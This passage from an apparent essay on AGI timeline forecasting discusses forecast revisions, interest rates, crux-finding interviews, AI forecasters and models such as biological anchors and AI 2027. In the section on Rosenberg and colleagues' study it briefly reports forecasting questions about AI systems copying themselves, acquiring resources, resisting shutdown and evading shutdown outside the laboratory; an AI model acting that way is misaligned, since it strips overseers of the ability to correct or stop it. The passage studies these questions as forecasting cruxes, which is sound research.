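| October 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| Early 2025 | 2031 | 6 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | 3½ |

The crowd's median fell by 37 years in under six years. This might suggest that forecasters were repeatedly too slow to learn the same lesson and should have expected the fall.

But the averaging rule applies to probabilities and expected dates, not to medians. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 51% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 49% chance of arriving in 2100, and will learn tomorrow which it is. Her median today is 2030. Tomorrow it will be either 2030 or 2100, with an average of about 2064. She is coherent, yet she expects her median to move 34 years later on average. Even for expected values, Augenblick and Rabin prove that we can't call a sequence of revisions too volatile to be coherent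 without some sense of scale, such as how uncertain the forecaster was at the start or the earliest and latest dates she thought possible.

A fair test would therefore track the probability that AGI arrives by one fixed date. If the 2020 forecast had a constant hazard rate, its median of fifty years away implies about a 16% chance of AGI by 2033. By February 2026 that chance had risen to about 50%. A coherent forecaster in 2020 could have given such a rise a chance of up to one in three, so it was mildly surprising. On Augenblick and Rabin's measure, a direct move from 16% to 50% has a movement of only 0.11. For a forecast that starts at 16%, an analyst using their formula can reject coherence at the usual 5% level only when movement exceeds about 2, equivalent to about eighteen moves of that size.

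The revisions may also reflect real surprises. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected less than happened. When progress is at the fast end of what people thought possible, a reasonable forecaster will revise in the same direction after each new result. One reader of Carlsmith's essay made this point about slow-moving processes in general, arguing that someone who is unsure how steep a trend is will revise repeatedly in one direction as the measurements come in. That direction is obvious only in hindsight, because the trend could as easily have been shallow.

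The Metaculus median could fall without anyone changing their mind if newcomers had shorter timelines than earlier users. About 1,900 people have now entered forecasts, many of them long after 2020, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the site attracts people unusually interested in AI.

Many forecasters don't provide many separate tests either, because they all watched the same events. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which tracks named individuals, found that they mostly moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. That is partly right, but people who answer surveys and people who build models read about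 the same new systems, and often about one another's forecasts.

The 2025 reversal shows the risk of adjusting a forecast by extrapolating from its past revisions. In early 2025, someone could have concluded from the record that the Metaculus median always moves earlier, and subtracted a few years from its 2031 forecast. Over the following year, the median moved later by two years.

### Interest rates

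Market prices also imply forecasts. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect AI to make them much richer within twenty years, or to kill them, have little reason to save now and some reason to borrow, so lenders would demand higher rates and borrowers would accept them. Since long-term real rates were low, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years, whether it turned out well or badly.

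A standard formula in economics expresses the part about growth:

*r* ≈ ρ + γ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ because it works like extra impatience.

The formula treats growth as certain, but the signal is much weaker when growth is uncertain. For example, let ρ be 1% and γ be 1, and suppose consumption normally grows by 2% a year but transformative AI would raise that growth to 10% from the tenth year onwards.

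| Investors' chance of transformative AI in year ten | Real yield on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 50% chance of transformative AI raises the bond's yield by less than a third as much as certainty does. The bond's payment is worth most to people if the AI boom never comes, so investors price it largely for that case. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group are not convinced transformative AI is near, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 20% chance.

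Rates also move for many other reasons. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded less than 2% in early 2023 and around 2.5% during 2025. If a rise of a full percentage point were due to AI alone, and investors had previously ignored AI, the model above would imply that they now see about a 30% chance of transformative AI. But government borrowing and central bank policy could easily account for the whole change.

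Low rates also have other explanations. Most investors may never have considered the question, and the few who have may not control enough money to move the market or may be unwilling to wait decades for a bet to pay off. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more to own some of the machines, which would push rates down. A trader who bets on extinction can't collect after it happens, so she can profit only by borrowing and spending more beforehand. An analyst who infers a date from bond yields has to reject or allow for each of these possibilities, so the resulting forecast depends at least as much on the analyst's assumptions as on the investors'.

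### Spending on data centres

Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, which seems to imply that they expect transformative AI sooner than bond markets do. Sarma and colleagues regard capital investment as a predictive signal because it "reflects informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Companies that build AI systems also know more than most bond traders about what the next systems can do.

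To work out what such a bet implies, one needs to know what the company would earn if transformative AI did *not* arrive. Suppose it spends $100 billion on data centres that will bring in $300 billion, in today's money, if AI can soon do most office work, and $80 billion if AI remains merely a useful product. The company breaks even if the chance of the first outcome, *p*, satisfies

300*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 100

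which gives a *p* of about 9%. If the useful product would bring in only $50 billion, the break-even chance rises to 20%. If it would bring in $110 billion, the company should build even if it is sure that AI will never do most office work. Outsiders seldom know which of these figures is closest, and the company may not know either.

Fear of competitors lowers the break-even chance further. A search or software company that doesn't build might lose existing customers to one that does. If losing them would cost $30 billion in the example, building is the better choice even at a *p* of zero, because the company would lose only $20 billion on the data centres. Executives may also be too optimistic, or may gain more from a success than they lose from a failure if shareholders and lenders bear most of the cost.

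The type of asset a company buys is evidence of when it expects demand. AI chips lose much of their value within several years as better ones appear, so a company that buys them now must expect strong demand soon. It would make no sense to buy them for a transformation in 2045. Land, buildings and power connections last much longer, so buying them is consistent with a wider range of dates. But demand for chips in the next few years could come from coding assistants and advertising, so even a large order is direct evidence of a revenue forecast and only indirect evidence of a forecast of transformative AI.

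Heavy spending and modest interest rates are compatible if a few companies are optimistic and most savers are not, or if the companies expect large profits without an economic transformation. Spending also tends to raise real rates when companies borrow to build data centres, because they compete with other borrowers for savings. An analyst who treats a rise in both as separate evidence may therefore be counting the same optimism twice.

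## Asking forecasters for their assumptions

An analyst who can talk to the forecaster has more evidence than dates, revisions and spending. Almost any forecaster will give reasons for a forecast, but those reasons may not be what produced it. In several methods, the analyst therefore asks for more forecasts as well as reasons, or infers the forecaster's assumptions from her judgments of many different cases.

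### Conditional forecasts

Suppose an economist thinks that transformative AI will come much sooner if companies manage to automate AI research. The analyst asks her for three numbers. She gives a 40% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2029. If it is, she gives transformative AI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, and if it isn't, a 10% chance. Her overall forecast for 2032 must then be

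0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34

If she had earlier given an overall probability of 20%, she would have to revise at least one of her numbers, because the cases in which AI research is automated already contribute 28 percentage points. She may learn something about her own view by deciding which number to revise.

For the economist, the automation of AI research is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would substantially change her forecast. One way to score a crux is to calculate the average squared change it would cause. Her forecast will rise from 34% to 70% or fall to 10%, so the score is

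0.4 × (0.70 − 0.34)² + 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.34)² ≈ 0.086

A question that would settle the matter completely would get the highest possible score, 0.34 × 0.66, or 0.224. This is also Augenblick and Rabin's measure of her present uncertainty. Learning whether AI research has been automated would therefore remove, on average, about 39% of that uncertainty.

A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. If a forecaster saw a 1% chance of an announcement that would raise her forecast to 99%, the question of whether the announcement will happen would score only 2% of the maximum.

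The Forecasting Research Institute scores cruxes with a different formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because it depends on the ratios between probabilities, it gives more weight to changes among very small ones, such as a move from 0.1% to 0.2%. The economist's crux scores 31% of the maximum by this formula.

Conditional questions have two possible meanings, and forecasters may not notice which one they are answering. Suppose an analyst asks for the chance of transformative AI by 2032 if Congress passes a strict AI law in 2028. The law itself might slow AI down. But Congress would be more likely to pass it if AI had become alarmingly capable, so news of the law might reasonably raise a forecast. An analyst who sees the forecast go up can't tell whether the forecaster thinks regulation speeds up AI or took the law as evidence that AI had become more capable.

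### Finding cruxes by interview

The economist could name her crux straight away. For people who can't, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) developed a one-hour interview and tried it on 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviews covered the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, but the same steps would work for a timeline.

The interviewer first asked for that probability. The interviewee then listed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise the probability a lot. She picked the best one and gave a new probability, assuming it had happened. They repeated the exercise for later dates, and the answers formed the branches of a tree. Afterwards a team of writers turned the events into 75 precise forecasting questions.

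To see whether the interviews had been worthwhile, McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their view of the risk. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But the best question in the set, about AI causing many deaths and governments responding ineffectually, would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. Because only eight people gave estimates, one strong opinion can move a question to the top of the list.

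Inferring another person's assumptions without asking them can be unreliable. To save the experts' time, McCaslin and colleagues had five people familiar with the views of worried experts guess which questions those experts would find informative. They guessed poorly. As a check, the researchers also included a question picked at random from those that both the guessers and the superforecasters ranked in the bottom half. The experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030, though only four to six experts answered each question, so this could be chance.

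One problem with the interviews was that interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. The interviewers had planned to ask everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but let interviewees choose their own years because these made little sense to people who expected rapid progress. Many forecasters also gave conditional probabilities that didn't fit their overall forecast until someone asked them to revise. Nobody knows how accurate such conditional forecasts are, though they can be a good record of what a person believes. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone try the exercise on four of the questions.

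### What two camps disagree about

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) used conditional forecasts to study a dispute over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, arguing and making forecasts. The worried group's median forecast of a catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median hardly moved from 0.1%.

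The participants looked for short-term questions whose answers would reduce the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Some popular topics did worse, such as whether American economic growth would average 4% up to 2030, which made no difference to the median member of either group.

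This is partly because the sceptics started so low. By the averaging rule, someone at 0.1% can assign at most a one in ten chance to ever reaching 1%. The study may also have missed the best questions.

The most informative short-term question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics these were other superforecasters, and for the worried group they were five well-known AI safety researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take such a change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than simply defer to it.

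The study's most useful results for timelines came from asking about more than one milestone. Both groups thought it very likely (about 90%) that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, so that question alone would not have shown how their assumptions differed. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics explained that many important tasks might still need people, that AI might be slow to master physical work, and that society might choose not to deploy it widely.

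Participants also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, which is close to some definitions of transformative AI. The median was 43% in the worried group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every member of the worried group. When asked what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe, ten of the 22 participants thought the risk would be higher, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no connection.

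The worried group was itself split over whether such growth would mean more or less risk. One member, whom the report calls Vincent, put the risk at 60% with such growth and 14% without it, because rapid growth would mean that AI had become very powerful. Stella, also a pseudonym, put it at 1% with such growth and 20% without it. The question counted only output under human control, so for her rapid growth would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI.

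A shared list of questions works less well when people break the problem down differently, which the LessWrong essay *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes as a common source of disagreement. Someone whose forecast depends on one remaining obstacle may have little to say about chips and investment. The essay suggests using the other person's breakdown and filling in one's own probabilities. If the two totals still differ, the analyst can at least see which step is responsible.

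### Three cruxes and four types of forecaster

Sarma and colleagues drew their cruxes from the published debate about AGI. They identify three:

- whether current methods, with more computing power and data, are enough to reach AGI
- how quickly AGI would spread through the economy
- how quickly AI would keep improving after it reached human level

They use the answers to describe several types of forecaster.

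| Type | Are current methods enough? | Spread through the economy | Later improvement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with small improvements | Probably fast | Fast, because AI speeds up AI research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | No, but specific new ideas would do | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | No, they have fundamental limits | Not specified | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
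| Economic sceptic | Perhaps | Slow | Possibly fast inside AI companies | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The last row gives a date for a different event, so the same person could be a scaling maximalist about AGI and an economic sceptic about its effects. Sarma and colleagues call these "ideal types" and expect many experts to be hybrids. They describe two positions on each of the first two cruxes and three on the last. The table covers only a few of the twelve possible combinations.

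The view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is close to pure scaling maximalism. He has said that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, as systems that are good at coding and research help to build their successors. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is harder to place. He argues that language models can never reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan, which sounds like the sceptical end. But in 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer, which is nearer the other end. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study also mixed the types. Some said AI needed fundamental breakthroughs, and others stressed how slowly people adopt new technology.

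A forecaster's profession is also a poor guide to whether they are, say, an economic sceptic or a scaling maximalist. When LEAP compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

A proper test would ask several hundred forecasters for their dates and their positions on the three cruxes. If the types are real, the positions should form clusters, and a forecaster's positions should predict her date. If not, the types describe arguments that people combine in various ways. LeCun's case suggests that people do combine them, and asking a forecaster about all three cruxes is safer than guessing two of her positions from her date.

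### Fitting a model to a judge

All these methods ask people what would change their minds, which they may not know. A technique called *judgemental bootstrapping* needs only their judgements. It comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person can't directly observe what she is judging and has to rely on cues. For example, a doctor who can't see a disease looks at a temperature, a blood test and an X-ray. These cues are related to both the disease and the doctor's judgement, and an analyst can estimate how they relate to her judgement without knowing whether the patient has the disease.

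An analyst gives a judge many cases described by the same cues, records her judgements, and uses regression to find the cue weights that best reproduce them. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg did this with 29 clinicians, each of whom had used 11 test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic.

To do the same for timelines, the analyst could write sixty imaginary descriptions of the world in January 2030. Each would state how many times a year METR's time horizon is doubling (*d*), what percentage of AI research is automated (*r*), and how fast investment is growing (*v*, in percent a year). The professor would give the chance of transformative AI within five years for each description. Suppose the best-fitting equation were

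forecast in % = 10 + 5*d* + 0.3*r* + 0.01*v*

With three doublings a year, 40% of research automated, and investment growing by 50%, the equation gives 37.5%. Without the growth in investment, it would give 37%. If the professor had always said that investment was the main thing to watch, she would need to explain why it has so little effect in the equation. She might reply that investment matters only because it leads to the other two factors, which the descriptions already included.

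However, the equation is only a fitted curve, so it can misrepresent how the professor thinks. If she ignores every cue until the last obstacle is removed, a weighted sum will still give each cue a moderate weight. The analyst can add terms for such interactions, but must first suspect that they exist.

Published timelines are much harder to use than imaginary cases because each person makes so few. A clinician sees hundreds of patients, but a timeline forecaster judges a single future and may revise her date once a year. An equation with four adjustable numbers, like the one above, can usually reproduce four forecasts exactly, whatever the forecaster was thinking. Even a longer record would hardly help to separate the effects of investment, computing power and time horizons, because all three have risen together. Forecasters also change their definitions of the milestone and rarely list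 the evidence they saw.

Pooling many people's forecasts gives more data, but the weights then describe an average forecaster who may not exist. Nobody can compare the professor's weights with the correct ones, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. The imaginary cases provide more data but don't fix this problem, and she may respond differently to three numbers on a page than to the real world.

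### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

The more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters on LEAP's panel write rationales for their forecasts and answer open-ended questions. In one round, panellists listed the cognitive limitations of AI, and the organisers used the most common answers to write a forecasting question for the next round. Forecasters who write out their reasons can bring up considerations that no interviewer would have thought to ask about.

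The assumptions forecasters give may not be what produced their forecasts. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave the wrong reasons for their own behaviour. In one of them, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. They said they had chosen based on quality. No one mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

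The wording of a question affects the forecasts AI researchers give in surveys, but respondents who were asked for a year probably wouldn't list that among their reasons.

Some participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study admitted that their reasoning had little to do with their numbers. One sceptic worked through Joe Carlsmith's breakdown of AI risk step by step and got about a hundredth of the probability he had given directly. He said he had been "hedging up", partly because he disliked forecasting 0%. Another doubled his estimate because most people's estimates were higher. A third revised his "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

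The reasons people give also depend on what they have to argue against. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute's summary of the study, reports that the worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter replied that this may come from the debate itself, because sceptics can point to the lack of precedent, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen now. The length of an argument may therefore be weak evidence of how its author came to believe the conclusion.

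Forecasters' reasons can still be useful despite Nisbett and Wilson's results, which were about people's explanations of *why* they did something. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking about while they do a task. Recording a forecaster thinking aloud as she chooses a number would therefore be better than asking her for an essay afterwards.

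An analyst can also test a stated reason by asking how the forecast would change if a particular piece of evidence appeared. Both groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study considered it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. Yet the median member of each group would not have changed her forecast if researchers published four demonstrations of this in different kinds of AI. The reason may have been less important than participants thought. But one participant said that such demonstrations would be easy to produce, which suggests that the question was a poor test. A related question, whether AI systems could evade shutdown outside the laboratory, was one of the strongest cruxes in the study.

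A reason can support a forecast even if it played no part in producing it. If the professor's 2035 began as a hunch, and she later found that earlier obstacles in AI had typically taken nine years to overcome, that finding could still support her date. Readers deciding whether to believe her should examine the finding, and they need to know where the hunch came from only if they want to predict how she will respond to news.

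### Questioning AI forecasters

People get tired of answering questions, which limits how many combinations of assumptions they can be asked about. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four yes-or-no cruxes, but considered this too laborious to ask of the experts. Ten cruxes would make 1,024 combinations. At a minute each, they would take a person about 17 hours, but an AI system could answer them all cheaply.

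AI systems have also become good enough at forecasting to be worth asking. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best ones now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. These are mostly specialised systems from forecasting companies, and he puts general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

To question an AI system about transformative AI by 2032, a researcher could choose ten yes-or-no cruxes and ask for the probability of each of the 1,024 scenarios, then for the chance of transformative AI in each. The answers can then be checked for consistency:

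- The probabilities of the scenarios should add up to 100%.
- The chance of transformative AI, averaged over all the scenarios, should equal the forecast the system gives when asked directly.
- The chance by 2032 should not exceed the chance by 2035.
- Rewording a question should not change the answer.

The researcher would need to ask each question several times, since the same system can give different answers to it. She could then change one crux while holding the other nine fixed and see how far the forecast moves. Alexander notes that if enough of the relevant variables are included, such comparisons begin to show which relationships the system treats as causal. This would help with questions like the one about the AI law, which might be either a cause or a symptom. The answers would also provide the many comparable cases that judgemental bootstrapping needs.

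Researchers can measure deference in a similar way. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, an early study of AI forecasting, GPT-4 and Claude 2 made each forecast twice, before and after seeing human forecasts. The size of the change shows how much weight a system gives to other people's opinions. Human forecasters often can't say how much weight they give them.

Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. A system that gave transformative AI a 7.4% chance every year, regardless of other facts, would pass all the checks. A developer could also add a program that adjusts the answers until they agree, which would hide the inconsistencies without improving the reasoning. The assumptions that emerge are the AI system's own. If a researcher asks it to answer as the professor would, it may guess no better than the people who tried to predict which questions experts would find informative.

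There is also little evidence that AI forecasters are good at conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander's essay and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand conditions. The systems have improved since, and the institute is preparing a new test. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

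Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the possible cases happens. If companies automate AI research by 2029, nobody will learn whether the economist's 10% for the other case was right. The institute is addressing this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play from that point many times. This may show how much worse AI systems are at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, if the difference is similar in the real world.

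Long-range forecasts are even harder to test. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents wrote 1,499 varied forecasting questions and determined the answers several months later. This makes it possible to score many short-term forecasts, but forecasts of what will happen by 2040 still can't all be scored before then. The record of forecasting AI progress is discouraging so far. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics in 2026, although top human and AI forecasters had seen only a 5% chance of this that summer.

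## Explicit timeline models and the judgements inside them

Forecasters who publish an explicit model need much less of this questioning, because their assumptions are written down. But they still have to choose the equations and the numbers, and many of the numbers that matter for transformative AI have never been measured. The best-known models since 2020 all depend heavily on their builders' judgement calls, and the forecast dates moved by years when those calls changed.

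### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a long draft report on when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI. The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so she used it to estimate how much computation the training would take. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain performs. Her central figure came from work by Joe Carlsmith and was about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though the true number could plausibly be a hundred times higher or lower.
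2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a system of similar ability.
3. Project how much computation a developer could afford each year, given the price of chips, the efficiency of algorithms and the most that anyone would spend on one training run.
4. Work out, for each year, the chance that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

The "anchors" belong to the second step. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, training would take roughly 10²⁴ operations, the number a brain performs in thirty years (10⁹ seconds). If developers had to repeat the work of evolution, it would take about 10⁴¹. Cotra made three estimates between these extremes, based on how much data neural networks need. They differ in how long a system has to act before its performance can be judged, which could be seconds or years. If that period is a thousand times longer, training takes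 about a thousand times more computation.

No experiment could show which anchor was right, so Cotra weighted the anchors by judgement. She gave 65% to the three neural-network estimates, 10% to evolution, 10% to an estimate from the size of the human genome, and 5% to the human lifetime. The last 10% covered the possibility that all these estimates were too low. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

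A simplified version of the calculation makes it easy to see which inputs matter. Suppose transformative AI needs ten billion (10¹⁰) times as much computation as a developer could afford in 2020. Chip prices halve every 2.5 years, spending doubles every two years, and better algorithms make the same computation go 30% further each year. These rates are close to Cotra's, and they multiply what a developer can afford by 1.32, 1.41 and 1.30 a year. The wait is then

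10 ÷ (log₁₀ 1.32 + log₁₀ 1.41 + log₁₀ 1.30) ≈ 26 years

| Changed assumption | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2046 |
| The brain performs ten times as much computation | 2049 |
| Feedback takes a thousand times as long | 2054 |
| Chips stop getting cheaper | 2058 |
| Algorithms improve by 200% a year | 2033 |

In Cotra's model, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation moves the forecast date by less than three years, while changing the assumed pace of algorithmic progress moves it by thirteen. Cotra based her figure for that pace, roughly 30% a year, mainly on one study of image recognition, and later research put it nearer 200%. Her projections of spending and chip prices were much more accurate. Tom Davidson's later model used the same kind of brain-based anchor and added the automation of AI research. It gave a date of about 2040 when he built it, and around 2030 with newer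 data.

### Pinpointing a date or bounding it

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the brain's total is almost no guide to what an AI will need, which depends on the algorithms people discover. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky also noted that 2050 was thirty years after 2020, a traditional interval for such predictions. He offered no model of his own and was reluctant to name a year, but he admitted that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022.

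The AI Futures Project judges the record of brain-based forecasts more favourably, because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used them in about 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s. But Moravec moved his forecast from 2010 to 2040 between 1988 and 1999. The method has produced dates of 2010, the late 2020s, 2040 and 2050, so at least one was likely to be good.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist complained instead that the report's detail draws attention away from the few assumptions that determine its conclusion, mainly that computation will keep getting cheaper and that enough of it will produce transformative AI. The table supports this. A reader could learn more about the date from an afternoon studying chip prices than from weeks studying the neuroscience.

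Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky that he valued the model for bounding the date rather than pinpointing it. On this reading, if developers will be able to afford brute-force training by the middle of the century, transformative AI probably won't take much longer than that, and Yudkowsky's point about undiscovered algorithms only makes earlier dates more likely. This is a good defence of a modest claim, but people quoted the report for its median. The bound also persuades only those who already accept that computation is the main thing missing, since someone who thinks AI lacks an idea that no amount of computation will supply has no reason to accept 2050 as a limit.

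### Doublings that get shorter

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate from measurements of AI systems and relied less on comparisons with the brain. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described, month by month, how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. That was their most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. The accompanying timeline model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

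The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The forecasters gave a probability of around 40% to growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T*₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then *n* doublings take

*T*₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] ÷ α

However large *n* gets, this never exceeds *T*₀ ÷ α. With their central values of 4.5 months and 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Starting from 15 minutes, the horizon after *t* months is

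15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

| Months from the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 5 working years | 64 hours |
| 42 | 6,800 working years | 161 hours |
| 45 | Infinite | 256 hours |

The choice of curve affects how much other disagreements matter. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. That disagreement shifts the forecast by more than two years if the horizon doubles at a steady rate (73 months against 45), but by only about eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last (37 against 29). The full model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, so even its "exponential" curve rose faster than exponentially.

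### Curves that fit the same data

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model, most of it about this curve. The date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on where the horizon starts. One reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median arrival of a superhuman coder was still 2035. Lifland replied that he would have given such a curve a much lower probability if AI had been that weak, so the probability he chose was meant only for the present horizon. That is reasonable, but it means the model could not have been used in 2020 to predict when the acceleration would come.

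The forecasters expected each doubling to take less time than the last, partly because METR's recent doubling time was about half the long-run figure, and partly because going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seemed to them a smaller step than going from one day to two. But titotal thinks the recent speed-up fits a faster but steady pace equally well, and that long tasks may be harder for AI because it has fewer worked examples to learn from. Lifland later put more weight on another argument, that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If he is right, the curve must eventually bend upwards, but the argument doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025, or that each doubling should be 10% shorter rather than 2%.

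titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable parameters, to show how little the data constrained the forecast. The curves fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. In another chart, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and endorsed none of them. Their predictions for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from within a year to never. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

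New data was slow to distinguish the curves. For May 2026, thirteen months after the forecast, the shrinking doublings in the table above imply a horizon of 2.4 hours and the steady ones 1.9 hours. METR's figure for Mythos was 3.1 hours, higher than both. A better test is to fit each type of curve to part of the data and see which best predicts the rest, as *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) did. Three of its four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One new technique might raise the growth rate only once, so the result is better evidence for the belief that progress would speed up than for doublings that keep shrinking.

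The forecasters preferred their second method, which began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They guessed how high scores could eventually go, then fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best people. To this they added estimates of how long AI would take to gain the other abilities a superhuman coder needs. But titotal read the code and found that it never used the date from the fitted curve. Each forecaster had entered a date by judgement, and Lifland explained that the fit had "informed" these dates. The write-up listed the dates in a table, but a reader could easily have thought that the benchmark scores determined them.

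Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. One was in how the code calculated AI's contribution to research, and correcting it moved the median by about nine months. All the corrections together, including those from a second critic, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%, which they still considered high enough to take seriously. Lifland's overall median had been 2030 even before the corrections, because he distrusted the model and had added time for errors he couldn't identify.

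### The AI Futures Model

The same group released a successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It simulates a leading company's "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The model divides progress into three stages.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The modellers extrapolate the time horizon and choose the horizon length that corresponds to an automated coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Partial automation speeds up research before that point. In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress speeds up if taste improves faster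 than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, it slows down until the company gets more chips.

The program runs this simulation many times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers from ranges a forecaster has chosen. The modellers acknowledge that only some of these numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The December version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. Most of the difference came from modelling more carefully how much partly automated research speeds up AI progress. The modellers said that their new equations had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had, so nobody could have predicted the revision just by following AI news that year.

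Kokotajlo felt that the new model's forecast was too slow. He had an intuition that automated coding was less than five years away, but he decided that the intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model.

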